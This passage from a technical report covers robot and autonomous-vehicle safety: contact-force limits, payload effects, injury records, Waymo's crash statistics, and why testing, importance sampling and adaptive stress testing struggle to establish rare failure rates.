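
The force limits mark the onset of pain. Researchers at the University of Mainz pressed a probe against 29 places on the bodies of 100 healthy adults and recorded when the pressure began to hurt. Zanella and colleagues trace the limits to these tests and to earlier recommendations from German accident insurers. The Mainz tests covered only slow pressing. ISO/TS 15066 doubles the limits for contacts shorter than half a second, except on the skull, forehead and face, on the grounds that tissue tolerates more force when the contact is brief. Fraunhofer IFF (2021), a German research institute, later pinched more than 100 volunteers and struck them with a pendulum to calculate limits for all 29 places.

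An arm that exceeds a limit will therefore probably cause pain, but it may not cause injury. Nobody can say precisely where injury begins. Zanella and colleagues explain that injury thresholds come mostly from studies of dead bodies, crash-test dummies and reconstructed accidents, which provide a lot of information about fractures but little about bruises. They consider the onset of pain a cautious substitute for these thresholds because pain starts before damage does. That reasoning holds for healthy adults like the volunteers, but it is much weaker for small children or frail old people.

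The contact area can matter more than the weight. The force limit is the largest tolerable pressure multiplied by the contact area, and Zanella and colleagues note that the published forces assume an area of no more than one square centimetre. Doubling the area doubles the permitted speed. If the sharp corner of a carton touches the chest over a quarter of a square centimetre, the loaded arm's speed limit drops from 0.45 to about 0.11 metres a second. A knife or screwdriver is more dangerous still, because it pierces the tissue that the model treats as a spring.

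The rule for the robot's mass is also crude. A better calculation takes account of the arm's posture and the direction of the blow:

1/m_R = uᵀ J H⁻¹ Jᵀ u

Here u is the direction of the blow, J is a matrix that converts joint speeds into the speed of the contact point, and H is a matrix that describes how the arm's mass resists movement at each joint. Zanella and colleagues applied this formula to a Franka Panda, a common research arm, with nothing attached to it. Averaged over many positions and 20 directions, the speed limit for a blow to the chest was 1.5 metres a second, and using the specification's fixed mass cut the limit to 57% of that. The fixed mass usually gives a cautious limit, but in some postures the true effective mass is higher, and the limit is then too high. The better formula requires an accurate H, which changes whenever the robot picks something up.

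Calling an arm safe on its own is therefore misleading. Zanella and colleagues report that ISO 10218-2:2025 applies the word "collaborative" to a whole application and no longer to a robot. According to *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues, 2026), the company that installs the system must now measure contact forces and pressures, and the instruction handbook must list the effective masses and contact areas. Those values apply to a particular gripper and load, but an arm with a policy that can pick up whatever someone asks for may lift a sponge and then a full kettle.

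### Braking, tipping, swinging and release

A load increases the distance an arm needs to stop. Suppose the motors of the example arm can supply 150 newtons of braking force at the gripper beyond what they need to hold up the arm itself. The empty arm, moving at one metre a second, stops in 5 centimetres. With 10 kilograms in the gripper, the same force has to stop 25 kilograms instead of 15, which takes 8.3 centimetres. If the arm is moving downwards, supporting the load takes 98 of the 150 newtons, and the stopping distance grows to 24 centimetres. Engineers have to include that distance when they decide how far from the robot people must stay.

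Braking can also tip a mobile robot over. Suppose a 60-kilogram wheeled robot has its centre of mass 40 centimetres above the floor and its front wheels 25 centimetres ahead of its middle. It holds a 10-kilogram box one metre in front of its middle and one metre up. The robot is stable when standing still, because its own weight exerts twice as much torque holding it down as the box exerts tipping it forwards. Braking at 3 metres per second squared adds 102 newton metres of tipping torque, but the robot can withstand only 74 more, so it starts to topple forwards. Without the box, it would have stayed upright by a wide margin.

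A hanging load keeps moving after the gripper has stopped. If a gripper moving at one metre a second halts abruptly, a sack hanging half a metre below it swings about 22 centimetres further. A long load can also move while the gripper stays in the same place. If a robot holds a two-metre plank by the middle and turns its wrist at one radian a second, the ends of the plank move at one metre a second, but a safeguard that measures only the gripper's speed would read zero.

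Sudden movement can shake a load loose. Most grippers hold by friction, and two fingers with a friction coefficient of 0.5 must each squeeze with 98 newtons to hold a 10-kilogram load still. If the arm accelerates upwards at 5 metres per second squared, each finger must squeeze with 148 newtons. A jump between two action chunks could therefore cause a drop even if the policy never commanded the gripper to open. The gripper may also open at the wrong time, as it did in some of the camera-fault simulations. A box released one metre up, while the gripper is moving sideways at 2 metres per second, travels 90 centimetres sideways before it lands.

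Standards address these effects mostly as duties for the designer. ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements* (2025), the part of the standard that covers the robot itself, has separate clauses on payload setting, stability, position holding and loss of power. Hartmann and colleagues say that the part on complete robot systems now has an annex on the risks and design of grippers, whereas the 2011 edition dealt mainly with holding on to the load when the power fails.

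The joint controller uses the payload setting to cancel gravity, so an error in the setting moves the arm. Suppose an arm reaches out 80 centimetres and picks up a 2-kilogram load that nobody has entered in its settings. The load adds almost 16 newton metres at the shoulder. With a joint stiffness of 100 newton metres per radian, the arm sags by about 9 degrees and the gripper sinks about 13 centimetres. It is more dangerous when the setting is correct and the load slips out, because the controller goes on cancelling a weight that is no longer there and the arm springs upwards by the same amount.

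A load can make a learned policy more likely to move the arm wrongly, as well as making the blow heavier. The policy has to cope with the load's effects through its observations. A joint that stops without overshooting when the arm is empty will overshoot if a load doubles its inertia and the damping stays the same. In a one-radian movement, the overshoot is about 4%, which carries a gripper at 80 centimetres' reach about 3 centimetres too far. If the demonstrations contained only light objects, the policy has not been trained on an arm that lags, sags and overshoots in this way, and its corrections may be wrong. Varying the load in simulation helps, as with the four-legged A1, but only for loads similar to the simulated ones.

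### Cars and lorries

A 1,500-kilogram car at 30 mph has about 135 kilojoules of kinetic energy. A lorry loaded to 36 tonnes, roughly the usual American limit, has 3,200 kilojoules at the same speed, 24 times as much. But the first blow to a pedestrian is not 24 times as bad because, as with the free hand, the person is so much lighter than either vehicle that the extra mass hardly matters. By the same two-mass calculation, a 75-kilogram pedestrian reaches 95% of the car's speed during the impact and 99.8% of the lorry's. Speed and the shape of the vehicle's front matter far more than the extra mass.

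The lorry's energy does damage when something has to absorb it. The lorry can pin a person against a wall or push through a queue of traffic, and its brakes have to turn the energy into heat. It also does far more damage to a stationary car than another car would. If the vehicles stay together after a crash at 30 mph, a car of equal weight pushes the struck car to 15 mph, while the loaded lorry pushes it to nearly 29 mph. An empty lorry, at perhaps 15 tonnes, would still push it to 27 mph, so most of the danger to the car's occupants is present even without cargo.

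Researchers fit curves that relate impact speed to a pedestrian's chance of injury. Brian Tefft's *Impact speed and a pedestrian's risk of severe injury or death* (2013) is widely used in the United States. Tefft analysed crashes from 1994 to 1998 in which a forward-moving car, van or other light vehicle hit a pedestrian, and adjusted the results to the pedestrians and vehicles of 2007 to 2009. "Severe" means grade 4 or above on a six-grade injury scale.

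| Average risk | Severe injury at | Death at |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 17.1 mph | 24.1 mph |
| 25% | 24.9 mph | 32.5 mph |
| 50% | 33.0 mph | 40.6 mph |
| 75% | 40.8 mph | 48.0 mph |
| 90% | 48.1 mph | 54.6 mph |

Tefft found that a 70-year-old pedestrian hit by a car faced about the same risk of death as a 30-year-old hit 11.8 mph faster. The crashes in the study happened about thirty years ago, and the fronts of cars have changed since, so the figures are better for comparing two speeds than for predicting what will happen to a particular person.

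A collision in Santa Monica, California, shows what braking can achieve. On 23 January 2026 a Waymo robotaxi struck a child within two blocks of an elementary school during drop-off hours. Other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles were nearby (NHTSA, 2026). The child had run out from behind a double-parked SUV, and the car was driving itself with no safety operator aboard, according to Good Morning America's *Federal officials investigate after Waymo self-driving vehicle strikes child near elementary school* (2026). The child had minor injuries. Federal records cited in KQED's *Waymo Under Federal Investigation After Robotaxi Strikes Child Outside Elementary School* show that this was the second time a Waymo vehicle had made contact with a child.

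In a statement quoted by Education Week (2026), Waymo says that the car detected the child at once and braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before contact. Kinetic energy depends on the square of speed, so the car had at most (6/17)², or about an eighth, of its original energy left. A falling object reaches 17 mph after 2.9 metres and 6 mph after 37 centimetres. On Tefft's curve, the risk of severe injury at 17 mph is about 10%. Extending the curve down to 6 mph gives roughly 2%, but a curve of this type never reaches zero, so its lowest part reflects the choice of formula as much as any real crashes. Tefft's averages also give little information about the risk to a child, whose head is much closer to the height of a car's bonnet.

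The speeds are Waymo's own figures, and the company also says, citing its peer-reviewed model, that the impact was significantly less severe than an attentive human driver would have caused. That comparison depends partly on how fast the human would have been going before the child appeared. With the same braking over the same distance, a car approaching at less than about 16 mph would have stopped before reaching the child. A careful driver passing a school at drop-off time might well have been going that slowly. The collision was still under investigation when Motor1's *Waymo Is Facing A Major Recall* (2026) covered a later problem with the company's cars.

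### Injuries on record

Most of what is known about how robots injure people comes from factory machines that repeat a written program. In *Robot-related fatalities at work in the United States, 1992–2017*, Layne (2023) searched the national register of workplace deaths by keyword and found 41 involving robots over 26 years. Stationary robots accounted for 83%. In most cases a robot moving under its own power struck the worker, often during maintenance. A keyword search misses any death whose record doesn't mention a robot, so the true number may be higher.

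Sanders and colleagues (2024) found 77 robot accidents between 2015 and 2022 in the severe injury reports that American employers must send to the federal workplace safety agency. The 54 that involved stationary robots mostly caused finger amputations and fractures of the head and torso, while mobile robots mostly broke legs and feet. Employers have to file these reports only for amputations, the loss of an eye or a stay in hospital, so the data leave out minor injuries and don't show how often contact is harmless. The finger amputations fit the contact model, in which the hand has by far the smallest margin when it is trapped.

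Suh and colleagues report that unexpected activation accounted for over 60% of the 303 human-robot incidents that Zuo and colleagues analysed in 2025. A worker believes that a robot has stopped and goes within its reach, and then it moves. A learned policy could make such accidents more common, because its movements are harder to predict than a fixed program's, or less common, if it can recognise a person and wait. We can't tell which from the existing records, because they come overwhelmingly from conventional robots. Accident counts also leave out the hours that people spent near the machines, so they don't give a rate to compare with the functional-safety targets.

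Humanoid robots have begun to injure people in public, but the evidence is poor. The OECD runs an online monitor of AI incidents, and software writes its summaries. One of them, OECD's *Child Injured by Humanoid Robot During Demonstration in China*, describes a Unitree humanoid kicking a five-year-old girl in the face during a martial arts show at a science museum in Xiangyang. She lost four teeth, and her family settled with the museum's operator. Another, OECD's *Humanoid Robot Demonstrations in China Lead to Injury and Safety Concerns*, describes a humanoid that collided with and injured an elderly spectator in Chengdu, and an XPeng robot that fell on stage in Shenzhen.

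The summaries attribute the Chengdu and Shenzhen events to malfunctions without giving an engineering finding. The kick in Xiangyang could have happened without a malfunction, because a robot that performs its kick perfectly will still hit anyone standing within range. If its foot had an effective mass of 3 kilograms, the contact model's speed limit for touching an adult's face would be 0.18 metres a second, which is far too slow for a kick in a performance. The failure may have been that the robot and the audience were too close together, which a better control policy would not have corrected. The industrial standard, ISO 10218-1:2025, would not have applied either. Hartmann and colleagues list service robots that interact with the public, and consumer products for the home, among the machines it excludes.

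The best-known claim about the strength of a humanoid comes from a lawsuit. Robert Gruendel, formerly head of product safety at Figure, the company behind Helix 02, alleges that Figure fired him in September 2025 after he warned executives that its robots could fracture a human skull. He also says that one robot malfunctioned and cut a quarter-inch-deep gash in a steel refrigerator door. Thubron's *AI robots with the power to crush skulls?* reports that Figure says his allegations are false and that it fired him for poor performance. Neither allegation describes an injury to a person. Gruendel's claim about skulls is physically plausible for a machine of a person's size, but the gash doesn't establish it, because the depth of a cut depends on sharpness as well as force. Measurements of the robot's contact force and effective mass would be much better evidence.

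## Why testing before release says little about very rare failures

An engineer with a force gauge can measure in an afternoon how hard a robot arm hits. Measuring how often the arm will make a dangerous movement takes far longer, because such movements are rare. Basic probability shows that a developer who tests a policy for months without a dangerous failure has learned only a little about its failure rate.

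### The bound from a clean run

Suppose a policy has a fixed probability p of failing dangerously in each trial, and no trial affects another. Its chance of getting through n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. Statisticians usually look for the value of p at which a clean run would have only a one in twenty chance:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so:

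p ≈ 3/n

After 300 trials without a failure, a developer can claim with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 1%. If the true rate were higher, fewer than one in twenty sets of 300 trials would have no failures.

For a machine that runs continuously, tests are counted in hours instead of trials. The machinery target described earlier, level d, requires fewer than one dangerous failure per million hours, so showing that a robot meets it takes about 3 million hours without a failure. That is 342 years for one robot, or 125 days for 1,000 robots running day and night. A single failure during the test raises the requirement to 4.7 million hours. A robot that only just meets the target has a one in twenty chance of running 3 million hours without a failure, while one that fails a tenth as often has a 74% chance.

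Counting tasks instead of hours doesn't make the testing practical. At 60 tasks an hour, 3 million hours is 180 million tasks. The AutoEval station ran about 850 trials a day, so it would need about 580 years to run that many.

### What trials of robot arms can show

Robotics researchers usually run far fewer trials than this. When Suh and colleagues tested π0.5 on a real arm with proprioception and working cameras, it succeeded ten times out of ten. The approximation 3/n is too rough for so few trials, but by the exact formula, ten successes in ten trials are compatible with a failure rate as high as 26%.

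Comparing two policies is even harder. In Gupta's simulations, Diffusion Policy scored 1.5 percentage points higher than VQ-BeT after 200 attempts each. The 95% interval for the difference runs from about 8 points in VQ-BeT's favour to 11 points in Diffusion Policy's, so either policy could be clearly better.

In *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* (2025), the Toyota Research Institute ran its real-robot comparisons in random order and didn't let the operators know which policy they were testing. Researchers who watch the results come in and stop once the new policy is ahead get too many false wins. *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* (Snyder et al., 2025) presents a test that allows early stopping without that error and needed up to 32% fewer trials than existing methods. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with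 Imperfect Simulators* (Badithela et al., 2025) adds many simulated trials to a few real ones and uses matched pairs to correct the simulator's bias, which reduced the number of real trials needed by 20 to 25%.

These methods make measured success rates more trustworthy in ordinary cases, but they don't make it practical to verify a one-in-a-million failure rate. Cutting the required 3 million hours of testing by a quarter still leaves more than 2 million.

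### Cars and flight software

The best-known version of this calculation for cars is in *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a report from the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. It starts from the 2013 death rate on American roads, which was 1.09 per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that automated cars do no worse, a developer would have to drive them 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving around the clock at 25 mph would take 12.5 years to drive that far.

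Showing that the cars are better than human drivers usually takes much longer. If λ₀ is the human death rate and λ₁ the cars' true rate, Kalra and Paddock put the miles required at:

n = λ₁ × ((1.645 + 0.842) / (λ₀ − λ₁))²

The two constants allow a 5% chance of wrongly declaring the cars better and an 80% chance of detecting a real improvement. If the cars cause 20% fewer deaths, showing it would take 11 billion miles, or about 500 years of driving by the same fleet. Showing a 5% improvement would take 215 billion miles. The required mileage rises this sharply because the calculation squares the gap between the two rates.

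A very large safety improvement takes far fewer miles to demonstrate. If automated cars caused 95% fewer deaths, they could expect 0.15 deaths in 275 million miles and would have an 86% chance of causing none. Injuries are also easier to study than deaths because they are more common. Kalra and Paddock calculate that 161 million miles would be enough to show a 20% improvement in reported injuries. Very unsafe systems can be identified in even fewer miles. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports one crash per 330 miles for Autoware.Universe, an open-source driving system, measured using simulation and a test track. That is about 1,000 times the human rate, and a few thousand miles of ordinary driving would have revealed it too.

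Software engineers had reached the same conclusion long before. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli considered flight-control software, which has a target of around one catastrophic failure per billion hours. By the rule above, showing that a program meets this target takes 3 billion hours of testing without a failure. They also considered having separate teams write several versions of the program and letting the versions vote, but this doesn't avoid the testing. If each version failed once in 100,000 hours and the versions failed independently, simultaneous failures would be extremely rare. But programmers tend to make mistakes on the same difficult inputs, and confirming that the versions fail independently would take as much testing as a single program needs.

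Littlewood and Strigini's *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993) considers an assessor who initially treats every failure rate as equally plausible. After t hours without a failure, the chance of another s failure-free hours is t/(t + s). A thousand failure-free hours therefore give an even chance of no failure in the next thousand, and about a 0.1% chance of none in the next million.

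### What the formula assumes

The bound of 3/n holds only if the trials are independent, the software stays the same and the test conditions match those of real use. All three assumptions are harder to satisfy with learned controllers.

A thousand trials in which an arm picks up the same mug from the same spot provide little more information than one. Suppose a developer runs 100 trials in each of ten kitchens, and whether the robot fails depends on the kitchen's lighting. The developer effectively has ten independent trials. If the robot never fails, the developer can be 95% confident only that dangerous failures would occur in fewer than 26% of kitchens. Running 1,000 robots at once has the same weakness if they all work in similar warehouses, because they have identical software and a situation that makes one fail will probably do the same to the others.

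Each software update restarts the count of operating hours without a dangerous failure. If a developer updates its 1,000 robots every week, each version runs for 168,000 hours, assuming the robots run continuously. A week without a dangerous failure shows only that the rate is below one per 56,000 hours, a bound 18 times the level d limit. Carrying evidence over from the previous version is reasonable when an update changes a small, separate piece of code. It is harder to justify after retraining a neural network, because adjusting the weights to fix one behaviour can unintentionally change the network's output in other situations.

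A change in conditions, such as payload, can be just as damaging. Suppose a fleet completes 3 million hours without a dangerous failure, but only 1% of them, or 30,000 hours, with heavy loads. The dangerous failure rate with heavy loads could then be as high as one in 10,000 hours. If a customer uses the robots for heavy loads 20% of the time, the overall rate could reach one in 50,000 hours, 20 times the limit of one in a million, even though the software hasn't changed and the test results were correct.

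The same thing happens when a robotaxi company enters a new city. By an earlier count, Waymo's cars had driven 5.4 million miles in Atlanta without being in a crash that caused serious or fatal injuries. Waymo would have expected human drivers to be in about 1.2 such crashes over that distance. Cars no safer than the average human driver would still have had a 30% chance of being in none.

### The heavy tail

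Developers fix the failures they find during testing, which should make the machine safer than its test record suggests. How much safer depends on how the remaining failures are distributed, as Philip Koopman argued in *The Heavy Tail Safety Ceiling* (2018).

Two hypothetical cars each fail about once in 100,000 miles. The first mishandles ten kinds of situation, each of which occurs about once in a million miles. The second mishandles 100,000 kinds, each of which occurs about once in 10 billion miles. Both companies test for 10 million miles, see about 100 failures, and then fix the cause of each one. The first company sees each of its ten problems about ten times and almost certainly fixes them all. The second fixes only about 100 of its 100,000 problems, so its car still fails about once in 100,000 miles.

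The second car has a heavy tail of rare situations. Engineers have probably never seen any given one, but together they cause failures regularly. Examples include a police officer whose signal disappears behind a lorry, and perhaps a child in a dinosaur costume on a scooter. Developers can get some idea of which car they have by counting how many of their failures were of a kind seen only once. If most were, most of the next failures will probably be of new kinds too.

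Henry Liu and Shuo Feng describe a related difficulty in *Curse of Rarity for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024). Dangerous events on the road are rare, and each depends on many variables, such as the positions and speeds of everyone nearby. Nearly all recorded driving therefore contains no information about them, which hampers training as well as testing. The difficulty also grows as the cars improve. Kalra and Paddock calculate that estimating a death rate to within 20% requires observing 96 deaths. That would take 8.8 billion miles at the human death rate and 88 billion for a car ten times safer.

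### Waymo's record

Waymo has now driven about as many miles as the RAND calculation required. It reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026, in Los Angeles, the San Francisco Bay Area, Phoenix, Austin and Atlanta. The record began in September 2020, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo makes case for robotaxi safety citing its data, including in Atlanta* (2026). The company compares its crashes with those of human drivers over the same distance in the same areas, counting crashes regardless of who was at fault.

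For some outcomes, Waymo reports the percentage reduction in crashes and the number of crashes avoided. Together these give the number of crashes Waymo had and the number expected from human drivers. The intervals in the table are calculated from those two counts and treat the human count as exact.

| Type of crash | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
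| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85–99% |
| Any injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 79–85% |
| Airbag in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% | 77–85% |
| Injury to a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% | 84–97% |

Chance can't plausibly explain these differences. The city figures imply that two of the three serious crashes happened in San Francisco and one in Phoenix. Waymo's cars did best at junctions, with 15 injury crashes where human drivers would have had 404. Their advantage was smaller in front-to-rear collisions, with 88 where human drivers would have had 169.

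Waymo's edition to December 2025 covered 170.7 million miles and reported 92% fewer serious crashes than human drivers, which again implies about three. The next 100 million miles therefore appear to have added none, where human drivers would have had about 20. But some recent serious crashes may be missing from the count, because Waymo marks a crash as "unknown" until it obtains the police report.

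The figures provide much less evidence about deaths. Waymo says it has not driven far enough to detect a statistically significant difference, and it doesn't report fatal crashes separately. In *Rise of the machines*, an independent preprint from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) counted 4,895 human-driven vehicles in fatal crashes over about 222 billion miles in Waymo's areas. At that rate, human drivers would have been in about 1.1 fatal crashes over the 50 million Waymo miles in the study. Waymo had none, but at the human rate that would happen by chance a third of the time.

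At the same rate, 271 million miles would produce about six fatal crashes. Waymo's serious category includes deaths, so its cars have been in at most three fatal crashes, apart from any still awaiting a police report. If the true number is zero, cars no better than human drivers would have had about a one in 400 chance of doing as well. If it is three, that chance would have been 15%. Publishing the number of fatal crashes separately would therefore be informative even at this mileage.

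The record also does not refute the RAND argument, which was about proof before release. Waymo drove these miles after release, on public roads among people who had not volunteered for a test. Crash counts also leave out hazards that hurt nobody. In 2026 Waymo recalled 3,871 vehicles because some had entered closed freeway construction zones, and Skeptic's *Driverless Cars and Human Error* reports 13 incidents but no crashes.

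### Which human drivers?

Most criticism of Waymo's figures concerns the benchmark, and it matters a good deal which human drivers are included. Changing Lanes' *Better Than Whom?* points out that the general driving population includes drunk drivers, people texting and seventeen-year-olds with learner's permits, so a car that beats the average may not beat a careful adult. Waymo replies that it is measuring its effect on driving as it is, and that nobody records how many miles sober, attentive people drive. That reply is fair if the question is whether robotaxis reduce injuries when they replace average driving, but it doesn't show how they compare with a good driver.

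The newer age of Waymo's cars explains little of its advantage. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises an analysis of insurance claims over 25.3 million miles, in which Waymo had 92% fewer bodily-injury claims than all drivers and 90% fewer than drivers of recent models. Waymo could also be compared with professional drivers. According to one report, New York's for-hire drivers have a better record than Waymo, but Miller disputes this in the newsletter Changing Lanes. Waymo says that suitable public data on taxi and ride-hailing crashes do not exist.

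The choice of streets has a larger effect. For San Francisco, Waymo uses a human rate of 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues at the IIHS use 1.27. Waymo's figure includes an estimate for the 32% of injury crashes that are never reported to the police, but the same correction would raise 1.27 only to about 1.9. Most of the remaining gap probably comes from where the miles were driven. Waymo weights its benchmark towards the dense districts where its cars drive most, while Teoh and colleagues used the whole urban area, including Oakland. Waymo's approach is better in principle because crash risk varies by district, but it makes the estimated reduction in crashes depend heavily on a statistical adjustment.

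The IIHS study still found a large advantage for Waymo without that adjustment. Teoh and colleagues read the crash reports that companies file with the federal regulator and judged which crashes an ordinary driver would have reported to the police. Waymo's driverless cars had 64 such crashes, a rate 68% below that of human drivers (interval 60 to 75%). The reduction was 76% in Phoenix but 35% in San Francisco, and in Austin, where the cars had driven little, their rate was slightly higher than the human rate. The judgements were subjective, though the researchers counted every "maybe" against Waymo.

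Of the 64 cars, 31 were empty. A robotaxi with nobody inside will have fewer injury crashes even if it drives no better. Waymo answers that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is in the car, and that airbag crashes fell by about as much as injury crashes. This suggests that empty cars account for only a small part of the difference.

Zipper (2026), in *We Still Don't Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers*, considers the question open. The Argument's *We absolutely do know that Waymos are safer than human drivers* disagrees, but concedes that Waymo's own researchers have done most of the analysis. The evidence favours The Argument on injuries for the streets and years covered. It doesn't extend to freeways, which the comparison excludes, to snow, which rarely falls in these cities, or to other companies. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) notes that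 the other companies don't publish their driverless mileage, so nobody can calculate their crash rates. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) compares the mix of crash types instead, which doesn't require mileage but can't show how often crashes happen.

The record also combines miles driven by different software versions over nearly six years. Waymo defends this as normal practice in vehicle-safety research and points out that recent versions account for most of the miles. Pooling is a sensible way to measure how the service has performed so far, but it provides weaker evidence about how the next update will perform.

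### Starting from prior evidence

The strongest objection to these calculations is that engineers always start with some knowledge of the system. They have seen minor failures, earlier versions and simulations, and a method that uses this knowledge should need less testing.

Rates of minor events can be measured sooner. Waymo's 5.4 million miles in Atlanta were too few to judge serious crashes, but enough for the company to report statistically significant reductions in injury and airbag crashes. But inferring severe harm from minor harm requires knowing the ratio between them. About one injury crash in 18 is serious in Waymo's human benchmark, compared with one in 61 for its own cars, perhaps partly because the company reports minor injuries more completely. This difference favours Waymo, but another machine could have few minor failures and a high proportion of severe ones. In the camera-fault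 simulations described earlier, a policy's success rate was a poor predictor of how violently the arm moved.

Bayesian statistics can formally include other evidence. An assessor states a prior belief about the failure rate, then updates it with the test results. However, the assessor can choose a prior that gives the desired answer. Conservative Bayesian inference reduces that freedom. The assessor states only one or two beliefs that the evidence supports, and the method assumes the least favourable prior consistent with them. Zhao, Strigini and colleagues applied it to road tests in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020).

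A simple version works as follows. The target is λ₀, one dangerous failure per million hours. Before testing, the assessor believes with probability θ that the robot is at least ten times better than this, with a rate no higher than ε, one per 10 million hours. In the least favourable case, a robot that is good has a rate of exactly ε, and one that is not has a rate just above λ₀, where it is most likely to survive the test undetected. After T hours without a failure, the odds that the robot meets the target are at least:

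θ/(1 − θ) × e^((λ₀ − ε)T)

For 95% confidence, the odds must reach 19 to 1. The table gives the clean hours needed.

| Prior confidence that the robot is ten times better than the target | Clean hours needed | Days for 1,000 robots |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5.7 million | 238 |
| 50% | 3.3 million | 136 |
| 90% | 0.83 million | 35 |
| 95% | 0 | 0 |

Prior evidence can reduce the testing from four months to five weeks, but only for an assessor who was already 90% sure. For an assessor who starts at even odds, it saves no testing compared with the original 3 million hours. One dangerous failure during the shorter test would cut the assessor's confidence from 95% to at most about 65%.

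The dispute is then about what justifies the 90%. A relay manufacturer has decades of failure data on similar relays. The developer of a new VLA has no comparable record for its network, and an older version's record supports the claim only to the extent that the new version behaves the same way. A conventional speed limiter beneath the policy is a better basis for strong prior confidence, because it is simple enough for engineers to analyse and test separately.

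## Searching for rare failures in simulation and staged tests

Waiting for a one-in-a-million failure takes too long, so engineers try to provoke it by running the policy in a simulator or a staged scene under conditions likely to make it fail. This can reveal a dangerous movement within hours, but it doesn't show how often that movement will occur in use, because the engineers chose the conditions.

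A developer needs one reproducible example to fix a fault, but needs a failure rate to decide whether a robot meets a target such as level d. That rate depends on how common the test conditions are outside the test. Suppose a search runs 10,000 simulated scenes and finds 500 failures. A more effective search might find 2,000 in as many scenes with the same robot, so neither 5% nor 20% is the robot's failure rate.

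### Importance sampling

The simplest way to estimate a failure rate in simulation is to sample conditions as often as they occur in reality, run the policy and count the failures. The relative error is roughly one over the square root of the number of failures seen, so an error of 10% requires about 100 failures. If the policy fails once in a million runs, that takes about 100 million runs, or more than three years on one computer at a second each. The 3/n rule needs only 3 million runs without a failure to set an upper limit of one in a million, but it doesn't estimate the rate itself.

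Importance sampling reduces the number of runs by drawing dangerous conditions more often than they really occur and then correcting for it. *Surrogate-Guided Adaptive Importance Sampling for Failure Probability Estimation* (2026) gives the correction as a weight, the ratio of two probabilities:

w(x) = p(x)/q(x)

P = (1/N) × Σ w(xᵢ) × F(xᵢ)

Here x is the full set of conditions in a run, p(x) is the probability of those conditions in reality, and q(x) is the probability the engineers gave them in the test. F is 1 if the run fails and 0 if it doesn't, and P is the estimated failure rate. If a condition occurs a thousand times as often in the test as in reality, each failure under it counts as a thousandth of a failure.

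Suppose a car in front brakes hard in one run out of 10,000, and the policy crashes in 1% of those runs. The true failure rate is one in a million. The engineers make the car in front brake hard in half of all runs, so each of those runs has a weight of 0.0001/0.5, or 0.0002. In 20,000 runs they can expect 100 crashes, and the estimate is 100 × 0.0002/20,000, which is one in a million. They get the same 10% error as before with 5,000 times fewer runs.

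The method can also give badly wrong estimates. Suppose the policy has another fault, unknown to the engineers, that makes it crash in low sun, also once in a million runs. The true crash rate is then two in a million. Only 10,000 of their runs have no hard braking, so they have about a 1% chance of seeing the low-sun crash. In the other 99% of cases they report one in a million, half the true rate, with an apparent error of 10%. If they do see the crash, its weight is about 2, which raises the estimate to roughly 100 in a million, 50 times the true rate. The estimates average out to the true rate over many repetitions, but a developer normally runs the test once.

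*Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026), which applies importance sampling to language models, calls this problem under-coverage and notes that the estimate can collapse even as the test produces more failures. In *Enhanced Importance Sampling through Latent Space Exploration in Normalizing Flows* (2025), a sampler that had to cover two separate groups of failures put many of its runs in the improbable gap between them.

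One safeguard is to draw a fixed share of runs from ordinary conditions. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) uses such a mixture to bound the weights. If half the runs are ordinary, as in the braking example, no weight can exceed 2. Without the safeguard, a single unexpected failure could have a weight in the millions. The safeguard limits how far one such failure can distort the result, but the runs can still miss the low-sun crash.

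Engineers can also refine their choice of test conditions as they go. They may train a fast approximation of the simulator, called a surrogate, to predict which conditions cause failures, and then focus the simulator runs on those conditions. *Efficient rare event estimation for multimodal and high-dimensional system reliability* (2025) reports accurate estimates for failure probabilities from 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000 in its numerical examples.

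All of these methods need p(x), the real frequency of each condition. Traffic engineers can estimate it for hard braking from recorded driving. Nobody has comparable records of how often a knife lies across a bowl in a kitchen, so for a household robot the weights would be guesses.

### Adaptive stress testing

Adaptive stress testing searches for the most probable way in which a system can fail. Researchers have applied it to aircraft collision avoidance and to driving policies, according to *Adaptive Failure Search Using Critical States from Domain Experts* (2023). A learning program, the solver, controls the surroundings of the system under test. *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* (2020) describes a loop that, for a car approaching a pedestrian crossing, would work like this:

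1. The solver chooses the disturbances for the next time step, such as the pedestrian's acceleration and the error in the car's measurement of her position.
2. The simulator applies them, and the driving policy responds.
3. The simulator returns the probability of those disturbances and reports whether a failure, such as a collision, has occurred.
4. The solver turns this into a reward and uses it to choose disturbances in later runs.

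At each ordinary step, the reward is the logarithm of the disturbance's probability. Adding logarithms amounts to multiplying probabilities, so the total reward is highest for the most probable sequence of disturbances. A run that ends without a failure gets a large fixed penalty, because otherwise the solver would maximize its reward by leaving the traffic undisturbed. The designer can add a smaller penalty based on how far the run was from failing, such as the closest distance between car and pedestrian, so that near misses guide the search toward failures.

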